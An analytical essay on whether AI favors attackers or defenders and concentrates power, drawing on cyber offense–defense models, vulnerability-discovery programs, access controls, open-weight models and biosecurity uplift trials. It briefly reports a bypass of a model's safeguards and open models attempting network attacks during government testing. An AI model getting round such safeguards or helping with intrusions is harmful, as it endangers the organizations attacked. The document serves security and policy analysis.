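# Will advanced AI shift the offense–defense balance toward concentration of power?

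## What the offense–defense balance is and how it changes as both sides invest more

The offense–defense balance is the relative ease of carrying out an attack and of defending against it. Scholars of international security developed the idea to explain wars between states, and the earliest of them focused on attacks meant to capture territory. Writers on cybersecurity, drones and biological weapons have since adopted the term. A wall that stops an army can't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password, so the balance has to be defined for a given goal, kind of conflict and set of actors. The claim that AI favors the attacker is incomplete without all three.

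Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question again because the same systems help both sides. A program that finds flaws in software helps intruders exploit them and owners repair them. If one side gains more, some actors will find it easier to overpower others, and power may end up in fewer hands. But AI could favor attackers without concentrating power, for instance if it led to a weapon that let any small group defeat a state. It could also concentrate power while favoring defenders, if it led to a defense that only one state could build.

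The political scientist Robert Jervis described the balance both by how much a dollar spent on attack achieves against a dollar spent on defense and by how much an actor gains from moving first. Most later writers use only the cost comparison. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

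Power, as the sociologist Max Weber defined it, is the ability to get one's way despite resistance, and it becomes more concentrated when fewer actors hold more of it. Stead and Hobbs build on this definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Their extreme case is a world in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in a self-sustaining and irreversible order. They list an AI advantage for aggressors as one route to that outcome, alongside uneven access to the best models and to the chips that run them. Power could therefore concentrate without any change in the offense–defense balance.

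When the balance changes, it can affect the distribution of power in at least four ways. Cheap attacks disperse power. George Orwell wrote in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" so long as nobody has an answer to it. Attacks that require scale favor the largest actors, as Orwell expected of a bomb that only three or four countries had the industry to build. Defenses that only large actors can afford leave smaller ones exposed or dependent on a protector. Fear of cheap attacks can also justify central control, since a government that thinks any laboratory could cause a catastrophe has a reason to watch them all.

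### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe 2019) shows that the balance between two neighboring countries can change even if both double their armies. Some definitions of the balance assume that it stays the same, because they consider only the ratio of the two sides' investments. The theorist Sean Lynn-Jones gave the example of a state that must spend $3 million to defeat one that spends $1 million, a balance of 3 to 1. If only the ratio matters, $6 million must be just enough to defeat a state that spends $2 million, but the attacker might actually need more or less.

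Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, a rule that gives the attacker's expected success for any given investment by the attacker (A) and the defender (D). Success might be square miles captured or computers disabled, and investment might be money, weapons or hours of skilled work. From this function they derive two measures of the balance. Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the least the attacker must invest to achieve a given result, so a higher number means an easier attack. Success-from-a-ratio is the attacker's expected success at a given ratio of the two investments, such as one to one. Either measure can rise or fall as both sides invest more, a change they call scaling.

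A ground invasion shows why this happens. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the border, while the attacker masses at a few points. Because defenders fight from cover, the attacker needs superior numbers at a point to break through (an old rule of thumb says three to one), but only so many troops can usefully crowd into one place. Garfinkel and Dafoe's graphs use ten points and a required ratio of two to one. If one unit is the most troops that a point can hold, then when each army has 1 unit, 0.8 units of attackers get through. When each has 3 units, 1.2 get through. When each has 5, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than twice that at any of them.

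At first, extra troops on both sides let the attacker send more men through thinly held places, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. Eventually the defender reaches defensive saturation, covering every point of attack as fully as is useful. This pattern, in which growing investment by both sides first favors offense and later favors defense, is called offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. Their example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. Cost was a significant reason France had not extended them along the Belgian border, so a war with twice the resources on both sides might well have gone better for France.

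The case that matters most for AI is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker knows and the defender does not. If the defender's systems contain N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws. The rest of the formula is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The attacker can't use a flaw that both sides find, because the defender patches it. With 100 flaws and 10 units of effort on each side, the attacker expects 10 × 0.9 = 9 zero-days. With 50 units each, the attacker expects 25, and with 90 each, 9 again. Ratio-for-success follows the same curve. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort against a defender who uses 10, 2 units against 50, and 10 units against 90. To hold the attacker to one, the defender therefore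 needs 9 times the attacker's effort in the first case, 25 times in the second, and 9 times in the third.

When both sides invest little, the formula matches an earlier, more pessimistic argument. The security researcher Eric Rescorla held that defenders gain little by hunting for flaws, since an attacker will rarely have found the same ones. This is true when both sides find 10 flaws in 100, but not when both find 90.

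In this model, better search tools count only as more effort on both sides. Technology can also create a new form of conflict or change how well a given force performs, and those effects are much harder to foresee. Most analysts before 1914, for example, missed how far machine guns and barbed wire had tilted land war toward defense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concede that AI's greatest effect may be of this unforeseen kind. They claim only that growth in numbers is the change analysts can reason about in advance.

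### Unequal defenders

The zero-day formula has only one defender, but studying concentration of power requires comparing at least two. In an illustration that uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula but is not from their paper, a large and a small defender have separate systems with 100 flaws each, and each defender faces an attacker with 5 units of effort. The large defender puts 25 units into finding its own flaws, and the small one puts in 5. AI then multiplies the efforts of both defenders and their attackers by the same factor.

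| Expected zero-days against | Before AI | Efforts × 2 | × 4 | × 10 | × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large defender (effort 25) | 3.75 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small defender (effort 5) | 4.75 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 0 |

Before AI, a fivefold difference in budget makes little difference to security, with the large defender facing 3.75 zero-days and the small one 4.75. After a fourfold improvement in tools, the large defender has found all its flaws, while the small one faces 16 zero-days. Equal improvement in everyone's tools can therefore protect large defenders while leaving small ones more exposed. This exposure may be temporary, since after a twentyfold improvement the small defender has found all its flaws too. How long it lasts depends on how fast the tools improve and whether small defenders actually get them.

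The example also depends on the systems being separate. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in patching a system as one defender, which is reasonable for shared software because one company's repair protects all its customers. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, grant that some of the large technology companies' spending protects their users in this way, but point out that users often run enough software of their own to need their own defenses. They call well-defended firms "leading-edge" and firms with old software, too few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge." In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

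Murphy and Stone object that OD-scaling depends on the defender responding. Many firms raise their security budgets only after a break-in. Until now, waiting may have been a tolerable risk, because there were fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable firms and many targets were not worth the labor. Once AI replaces that labor, waiting becomes too risky. In the table's terms, a trailing-edge firm can do worse than the small defender, because its effort may stay at 5 while the attacker's grows.

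### When saturation is possible

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize from armies and software flaws to any attack that can come at many separate points. Four conditions together suffice for OD-scaling, though it can also occur without them:

- Local defense superiority. Where the defender covers a point fully, an attack on that point gains roughly nothing.
- Defensive saturation. Above some level of investment, the defender covers all points fully.
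- Gap exploitation. At some lower level, the attacker covers at least one point much better than the defender does, and is likely to gain by it.
- Aggregative success. The attack as a whole achieves about nothing if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. Let A be the number of missiles fired at a warship and D the number of interceptors that the ship fires back, shared out evenly. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is then

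E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

With Q = 0.8, P = 0.5 and two interceptors per missile, 10 missiles yield 2 hits and 100 missiles yield 20. The share that hits stays at one in five, but whether a ship sinks depends on the number of hits. To prevent this growth in hits, the defender would need enough interceptors in the air to block every path to the ship, and they would obstruct and destroy one another long before that point. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect purely offensive scaling. A state that can build hundreds of missiles gains an advantage even over an opponent that keeps buying two interceptors for each one.

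Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about swarms of armed drones, which were speculative when they wrote. Defending drones could coordinate their movements, hover in one region and take on several attackers in turn, so they might fill the air around a target. If so, growing swarms would help attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and the argument matters much less if the main defense against drones is guns rather than other drones.

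### Loosening the assumptions

The zero-day formula simplifies by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. The general model is also limited to a single round in which both sides commit everything at once.

The defender benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they may if they use highly optimized search tools. In the extreme case, where both sides find flaws in the same order, an attacker who searches no harder than the defender finds nothing the defender has missed. This offsets some of the attacker's early gain from scale, so Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automated search ambiguous. Access to tools also matters, though the formula doesn't show this. Discoveries should overlap a good deal if everyone uses the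 same AI model, but not if the attacker has a model the defender lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also leaves open whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more, and says the answer depends partly on choices about model access.

The assumption that the stock of flaws is fixed is harder to justify, because companies add features, suppliers change their code, and even repairs introduce flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models open flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when it appears and leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it, whichever happens first. The defender patches at a fixed overall rate, while attacks become more frequent as the queue grows. In the paper's example, five flaws appear per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. If AI multiplies the arrival of flaws,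 the attacks and the patching by four, the backlog stays the same but exploits rise to 8.24 per unit of time. If patching alone does not speed up, they rise to 13.23.

The fourfold factor is an assumption. In the symmetric case, everything happens four times as fast, so attackers exploit about 41 percent of new flaws both before and after, compared with 66 percent without AI on defense. Even with a constant percentage, a hospital could suffer four times as many break-ins a year. The model still shows something like saturation. In another run with 100 new flaws per unit of time, a defender whose patching capacity equals the rate of arrival suffers 6.79 breaches, and one with twice that capacity suffers 0.29. The defender has to stay ahead of new flaws rather than work through a finite list, and Garfinkel and Dafoe attach the same condition to their long-run optimism.

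A defender whose capabilities grow as fast as the attackers' can still fall behind. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models each unpatched flaw as attracting a growing number of attackers, as when news of a working exploit spreads. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the defender's discovery rate and its net patching rate, which is the rate at which it clears flaws minus the rate at which new ones arrive. In the paper's starting case, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and net patching at 0.20, and attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. When AI doubles both sides' capabilities, discovery rises to 0.50, and net patching rises to 1.20 because new flaws still arrive at the same rate. Attacker growth is the rate at which attackers attract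 others minus the rate at which they finish and leave. AI doubles only the first of these, so growth rises to 0.55. That exceeds the discovery rate, so the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

The average is infinite because a few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time dominate it. This result depends on the crowd never losing interest, and in a second version, where interest fades, the average stays finite. The useful, narrower point is that the defender's slowest step, here finding the flaws, can lag behind even when both sides' tools improve equally.

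Garfinkel and Dafoe guess that the pattern would usually hold beyond a single round, but they did not explore this in depth. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives one reason for doubt: the two sides' investments respond to each other. In Bono's model, the attacker's AI strengthens attacks whatever the defender does, and it also wears down the defender's AI, for example by learning to evade a detection system. When the defender deploys more AI, the attacker has more to wear down, so the defender's spending at first raises the attacker's return on AI. Once the defense is strong enough, it lowers the return on further attack spending. The contest settles in the defender's favor if the attacker's AI wears defenses down slowly, but both sides end up spending heavily if it does so quickly.

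In Bono's analysis, the attacker's relative advantage can also grow with the number of systems an organization has to protect. Suppose the organization must divide a fixed capacity for processing warnings among ten systems. If a warning on one system does not help on another, the attacker's advantage is ten times what it is with one system. If every warning helps on every system, the number of systems makes no difference. Halfway between these two cases, ten systems raise the advantage by a factor of about 1.8.

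Bono argues, without a formal proof, that the same logic applies across organizations. Each firm's private defenses partly steer attackers toward other firms, while pooled warnings protect everyone, so firms spend too much on private defenses and contribute too little to pooled warnings. An organization that sees attacks on thousands of customers, such as a large security or cloud company, could pool the warnings. If such a company did this, small firms would be safer but also more dependent on it.

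Garfinkel and Dafoe leave open whether power concentrates and whether offensive advantage makes war more likely. Jervis and many others hold that it does make war more likely, because states that can easily conquer one another have reason to arm and to strike first. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, agree, but argue that states fare worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage. At high levels, wars are shorter and can end in unification, as when the state of Qin conquered the rest of China by 221 BC. In their model, states benefit from unification because the victor has no rivals left to arm against, but this also means that power has been concentrated.

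## Software flaws: whether AI helps attackers or defenders, and who gets the tools

After a defender finds a flaw, someone must confirm that it is real, write a patch that doesn't break the program, and publish the patch. Every organization that runs the software must then install it. The zero-day formula leaves out these steps and counts a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. An attacker only has to find a flaw that the target hasn't closed and write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. AI speeds up both the defender's and the attacker's work, but some steps more than others.

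### From discovery to an installed patch

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that finds software flaws and writes exploits with little human guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the flaws it found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Such a model helps anyone who has it search faster, so the advantage in finding flaws depends on who has access.

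Checking suspected flaws takes defenders longer than it takes attackers. A memory error is easy to confirm because it crashes the program, but no automatic test can confirm that a program is missing a permission check. Within weeks, the roughly 50 organizations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck in cybersecurity. Attackers don't have this backlog, because one working flaw may be enough for them.

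AI models can also write repairs, but less reliably. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI systems paired tasks in five software environments, which were to exploit a flaw and to repair it while keeping the program working. Neither descriptions of the flaws nor fixes for them were public, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, repairs scored higher than attacks in two environments (0.50 to 0.33 and 0.38 to 0.32) and lower in the other three, including two where no repair earned any credit. Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well rather than a random sample, and the two tasks have different criteria for success. The results therefore show that repair can be harder than attack, but they can't be used to estimate how often this is true.

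Given 209 publicly known memory flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 161 working exploits and 175 repairs. The stronger GPT-5.5 wrote 40 more working exploits (201) but only 3 more repairs (178).

A repair that stops one exploit may not stop the next. In the nonpublic environments, after the defender had blocked the original exploit, another succeeded in 92 of 524 tests, or about 18 percent. Some of those tests ran before the defender had finished the repair. In a separate contest, the attacker could read each patch before responding, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure overstates the attacker's skill, because the attacker also won a round if the repair broke the program. The AI systems also judged their own work poorly. Of 12 repairs that they reported as complete, 9 earned less than full credit, so someone still has to check each patch before it ships.

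Once a developer publishes a patch, attackers can see where the flaw was, and they race to write an exploit before users install the patch. AI helps directly with writing the exploit, but installing the patch depends on how each organization runs its systems.

### Why attackers can automate more freely

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), focused on this difference in a blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Chismon argues that attackers' problems are mostly technical and have a clear measure of success. An exploit either works or doesn't, so an automated system can keep trying until one does. Defensive work often has no such measure.

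Mistakes also tend to hurt defenders more than attackers. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad patch can cut off remote access for a whole company, and a bad firewall rule can stop it from doing business. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's computers and a botched defense that does the same. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders "cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can."

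This argument is strongest for installing patches and responding to a break-in, and weakest for finding flaws. A software company can search a copy of its code without endangering anything, and a crash is as clear a signal to the company as to an attacker. Chismon is also describing present conditions, which could change. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses in government networks automatically, though Chismon concedes that nobody has yet made such actions safe enough to rely on.

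One reason AI may favor defenders in the longer run is that a repair can remove a flaw for good. Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to check new code before release, and such models could also rewrite old programs in languages that prevent memory errors. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers knew about, and the developers patched it before anyone exploited it. Defenders also have lasting advantages. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that they decide how their networks are laid out and can monitor what happens inside them, but that attackers can choose the target and the timing.

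The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favor attackers in the near term and sees potential benefits in the long term. This matches OD-scaling, in which attackers gain the advantage first and defenders gain it later, provided that defenders stay ahead of new flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski say a growing source of new flaws is software that people with little coding expertise write using AI, some of which ends up in companies' systems.

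### What Project Glasswing changed

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by letting selected organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) measured the project's effect by comparing 13 large American members with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models, over the six months before and the six months after the April launch. The comparison assumes that, without the project, both groups' disclosures of flaws would have grown at the same rate.

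Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month on a base of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of the flaws it published each month, and afterward they found 32. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China and found a smaller, less certain rise of about 40 percent. That comparison covers only the first two months because some of the 26 may have gained access in June.

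Vendors took no longer than before to fix the flaws that one outside program reported to them, so repairs kept pace with disclosures. But vendors may not have fixed flaws as fast as they were being found. The extra disclosures across the 13 firms total about 470 a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners found within weeks.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterward, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, a decline Mosk calls "suggestive rather than established." Even if the decline is real, it doesn't show that Glasswing prevented attacks, because the share also falls when firms disclose more flaws that attackers aren't using. For example, if attackers exploit 14 of a firm's 1,000 disclosed flaws and the firm then discloses another 1,000 that no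 attacker was using, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.7 percent even though attackers still exploit 14.

Mosk's counts fit this explanation. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, and this number did not change relative to the large firms outside China. If early discovery prevents attacks, exploited zero-days should become less frequent, but the Glasswing firms have only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year. Attackers had also prepared most of that period's zero-day attacks before the launch. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

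Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches, so the study measures what vendors did rather than how secure their customers became. Attackers also lacked Mythos Preview during these months, so the results show what defenders can do with a head start. Mosk expects the outcome to depend on the two sides' relative capabilities once attackers have comparable models.

Some of the benefit reached firms outside the program. Independent researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend, but the researchers moved to code that Mythos Preview had not searched rather than leaving the field.

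### The attacks of late 2026

Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, but by late September observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. There was still no such rise in early November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But on November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

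Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers take software that security professionals use to test their own defenses and run it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that none of the weaknesses involved was new, but an AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The tools are noisy, so they are easy to detect, and good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

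The rise is compatible with Mosk's results because AI is helping the two sides in different places. Defenders with early access cleaned up the code of the largest vendors. Attackers gained against organizations that had left old weaknesses open, much as the small defender fell behind in the earlier example. Such attacks are also cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC estimate from March 2026 that a full AI-run attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65.

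Attackers using AI may not remain limited to known weaknesses. On December 1 the NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, and nobody had planted a flaw in it. The exercise measures what models can do rather than what attackers are doing, but the result makes basic security look like a less complete defense than it did in November.

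### Who gets the tools

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members because their software was important. The 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, were all based in the United States, and more than 40 other organizations received access at the same time. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it opened a wider program that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access.

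Choosing members this way spreads the benefit of each repair widely, but it does less for a small clinic or town council whose weak points are its own passwords, settings and outdated machines. Murphy and Stone call these trailing-edge organizations, and many of them would lack the staff to act on a model's findings even if they had access to one. Woodward and Rogoyski extend the term to countries that face attackers with frontier models but can't get equivalent tools for their defenders.

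The US government showed in June how quickly a country can lose access to advanced AI models. Amazon had told White House officials about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to Mythos or Fable, its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

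On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos, and on July 1 Fable returned to users abroad with tighter safeguards. Businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning. The French president responded that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Both the company that built these defensive tools and the government with authority over that company therefore control them.

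Anthropic defends restricted access as a way to give defenders time to close flaws before attackers have the means to find them. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and it warned that some might release them without safeguards. It also admitted that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did.

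The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that restricted releases and export controls let a few companies and agencies decide who may use powerful AI and what answers users receive. The government can also use these measures to discipline a company it has fallen out with. Restriction also draws attention away from patching and resilience, at a time when the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the main US civilian cybersecurity agency's budget.

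The Stimson Center and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will likely need the most advanced tools. They differ over whether temporary restrictions will end and what happens in the meantime. Mosk's results support Anthropic to the extent that the firms with access used the time to find and fix flaws. But a head start protects people only from flaws whose patches they install before attackers catch up.

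### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, weaken companies' and governments' control over who gets the tools. The Stimson Center favors them because they are cheap to adapt, can run privately on an organization's own machines, and let many outsiders look for problems. They also offer some protection to a country worried about another June 12, because nobody can switch off a model it has already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this protection is incomplete, since many of the leading open models are Chinese and Beijing could restrict future ones.

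Open-weight models also help attackers, and their developers cannot withdraw them from someone who misuses them. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It broke all the way through a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so those models would have given ordinary users less help with such attacks.

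How long restricted access can delay attackers depends largely on how far open models trail the frontier. In June the Stimson Center cited researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that they trail by six to nine months. For cyber tasks, Mosk's November paper cites a shorter estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed like American models released four to seven months earlier. The gap can be smaller still on individual tasks. In the five nonpublic environments that Heldt and colleagues built, Kimi K3 scored 0.52 on attack, close to the 0.60 scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On repair, Kimi K3 scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.22.

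Open weights spread power, but perhaps not to the organizations that most need protection. A capable company or state excluded by Anthropic's terms can use a downloaded model to check its own code. But a firm that is slow to install free patches is unlikely to run a model to find more flaws, and the NCSC has already seen attackers use open models against such firms.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

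Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so users have to switch to different algorithms because correcting a line of code won't remove them. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

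The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their public statements after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The companies will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

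Secrecy gives defenders time to change algorithms, which is also the argument for giving them a head start. But it leaves two companies, and whatever part of the government they have briefed, with attack knowledge that no one else has. Such knowledge could in principle help its holder overpower a state, though the companies say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Outside researchers can't easily check that judgment without knowing the attack methods.

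The exclusivity may not last, because two laboratories found such weaknesses separately within months, and their statement warns that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. An organization that needs several more years will be vulnerable in the meantime if anyone else makes the same discovery.

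## Pathogens and drones: whether small groups gain the power to attack

The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 gave two large companies rare knowledge of how to attack. Pathogens and cheap drones raise the opposite fear, that AI will let a few people kill thousands or millions.

To carry out a biological attack, a group has to plan it, obtain materials, produce the agent, keep it usable and release it, all without attracting attention. AI can help most where attackers lack knowledge, for example by explaining research papers or suggesting why an experiment failed. It can't supply the materials or hold a secret team together for years.

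How much this help matters depends on who gets it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone attackers to gain mainly information, while organized groups can pool skills and equipment to act on it. Laboratory insiders can bypass many safeguards. States gain less relative to what they already have, though a modest improvement could matter more in a large program. The historical record is thin, as Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the American anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory sent them.

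### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modeled on reconstructing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading AI models with the safety filters off. Five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) and four in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks.

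Nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect. The AI group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, though the range again includes no benefit.

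AI seems to help more with work at a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on such biology tasks as novices with only the internet. But doing well on these tasks doesn't mean someone can write a workable attack plan. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks using a search engine, an unreleased Amazon model, or first one and then the other. Expert graders, who did not know which plans had AI help, found that AI gave a material benefit only in the radiological plans, and Amazon added safeguards in that area before releasing the model. The biological plans benefited least. Nobody carried out a plan, so the scores are experts' guesses about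 what would have worked.

Skeptics attribute such results to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that much of it belongs to teams rather than individuals and disappears when the teams break up. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia, but still needed five years and a visit from the designers to produce the weapon. The secrecy that protects covert groups also makes it harder for them to learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that novices can't tell when an AI model's advice is wrong.

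Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, think this barrier is weaker than it looks. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish basic techniques, which a novice can learn alone in weeks, from diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic techniques. The two sides are partly discussing different attacks, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are state programs that had to produce weapons on a military scale.

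A second look at the 2025 trial supports SecureBio's side on one point. In one core task, 56 participants in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 finished, which suggested that the rest lacked the manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work. The success rate at the hands-on step was as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. But the 29 may have been the more careful participants, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41 percent suggests.

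Even if AI helps novices a lot in the laboratory, attacks may not increase much. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and subject experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median guess was that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed. After learning the real figure, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The outbreak estimates include laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

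Trained biologists may gain more from AI than novices, because they can judge its advice and already have laboratories. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that run biological design software for people who couldn't use it themselves, and that let experts test far more designs. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says the five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists. The small groups most likely to benefit are therefore skilled ones, and far fewer people have those skills than have a chatbot.

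### Defending a whole population

Companies that make DNA to order can screen both the order and the customer, and this check works regardless of what advice the customer got from AI. But Chan and colleagues report that AI-redesigned proteins got past screening tools that look for resemblance to known hazards, and that revised tools then caught many more. Desktop machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory weaken the check further unless manufacturers build screening into them.

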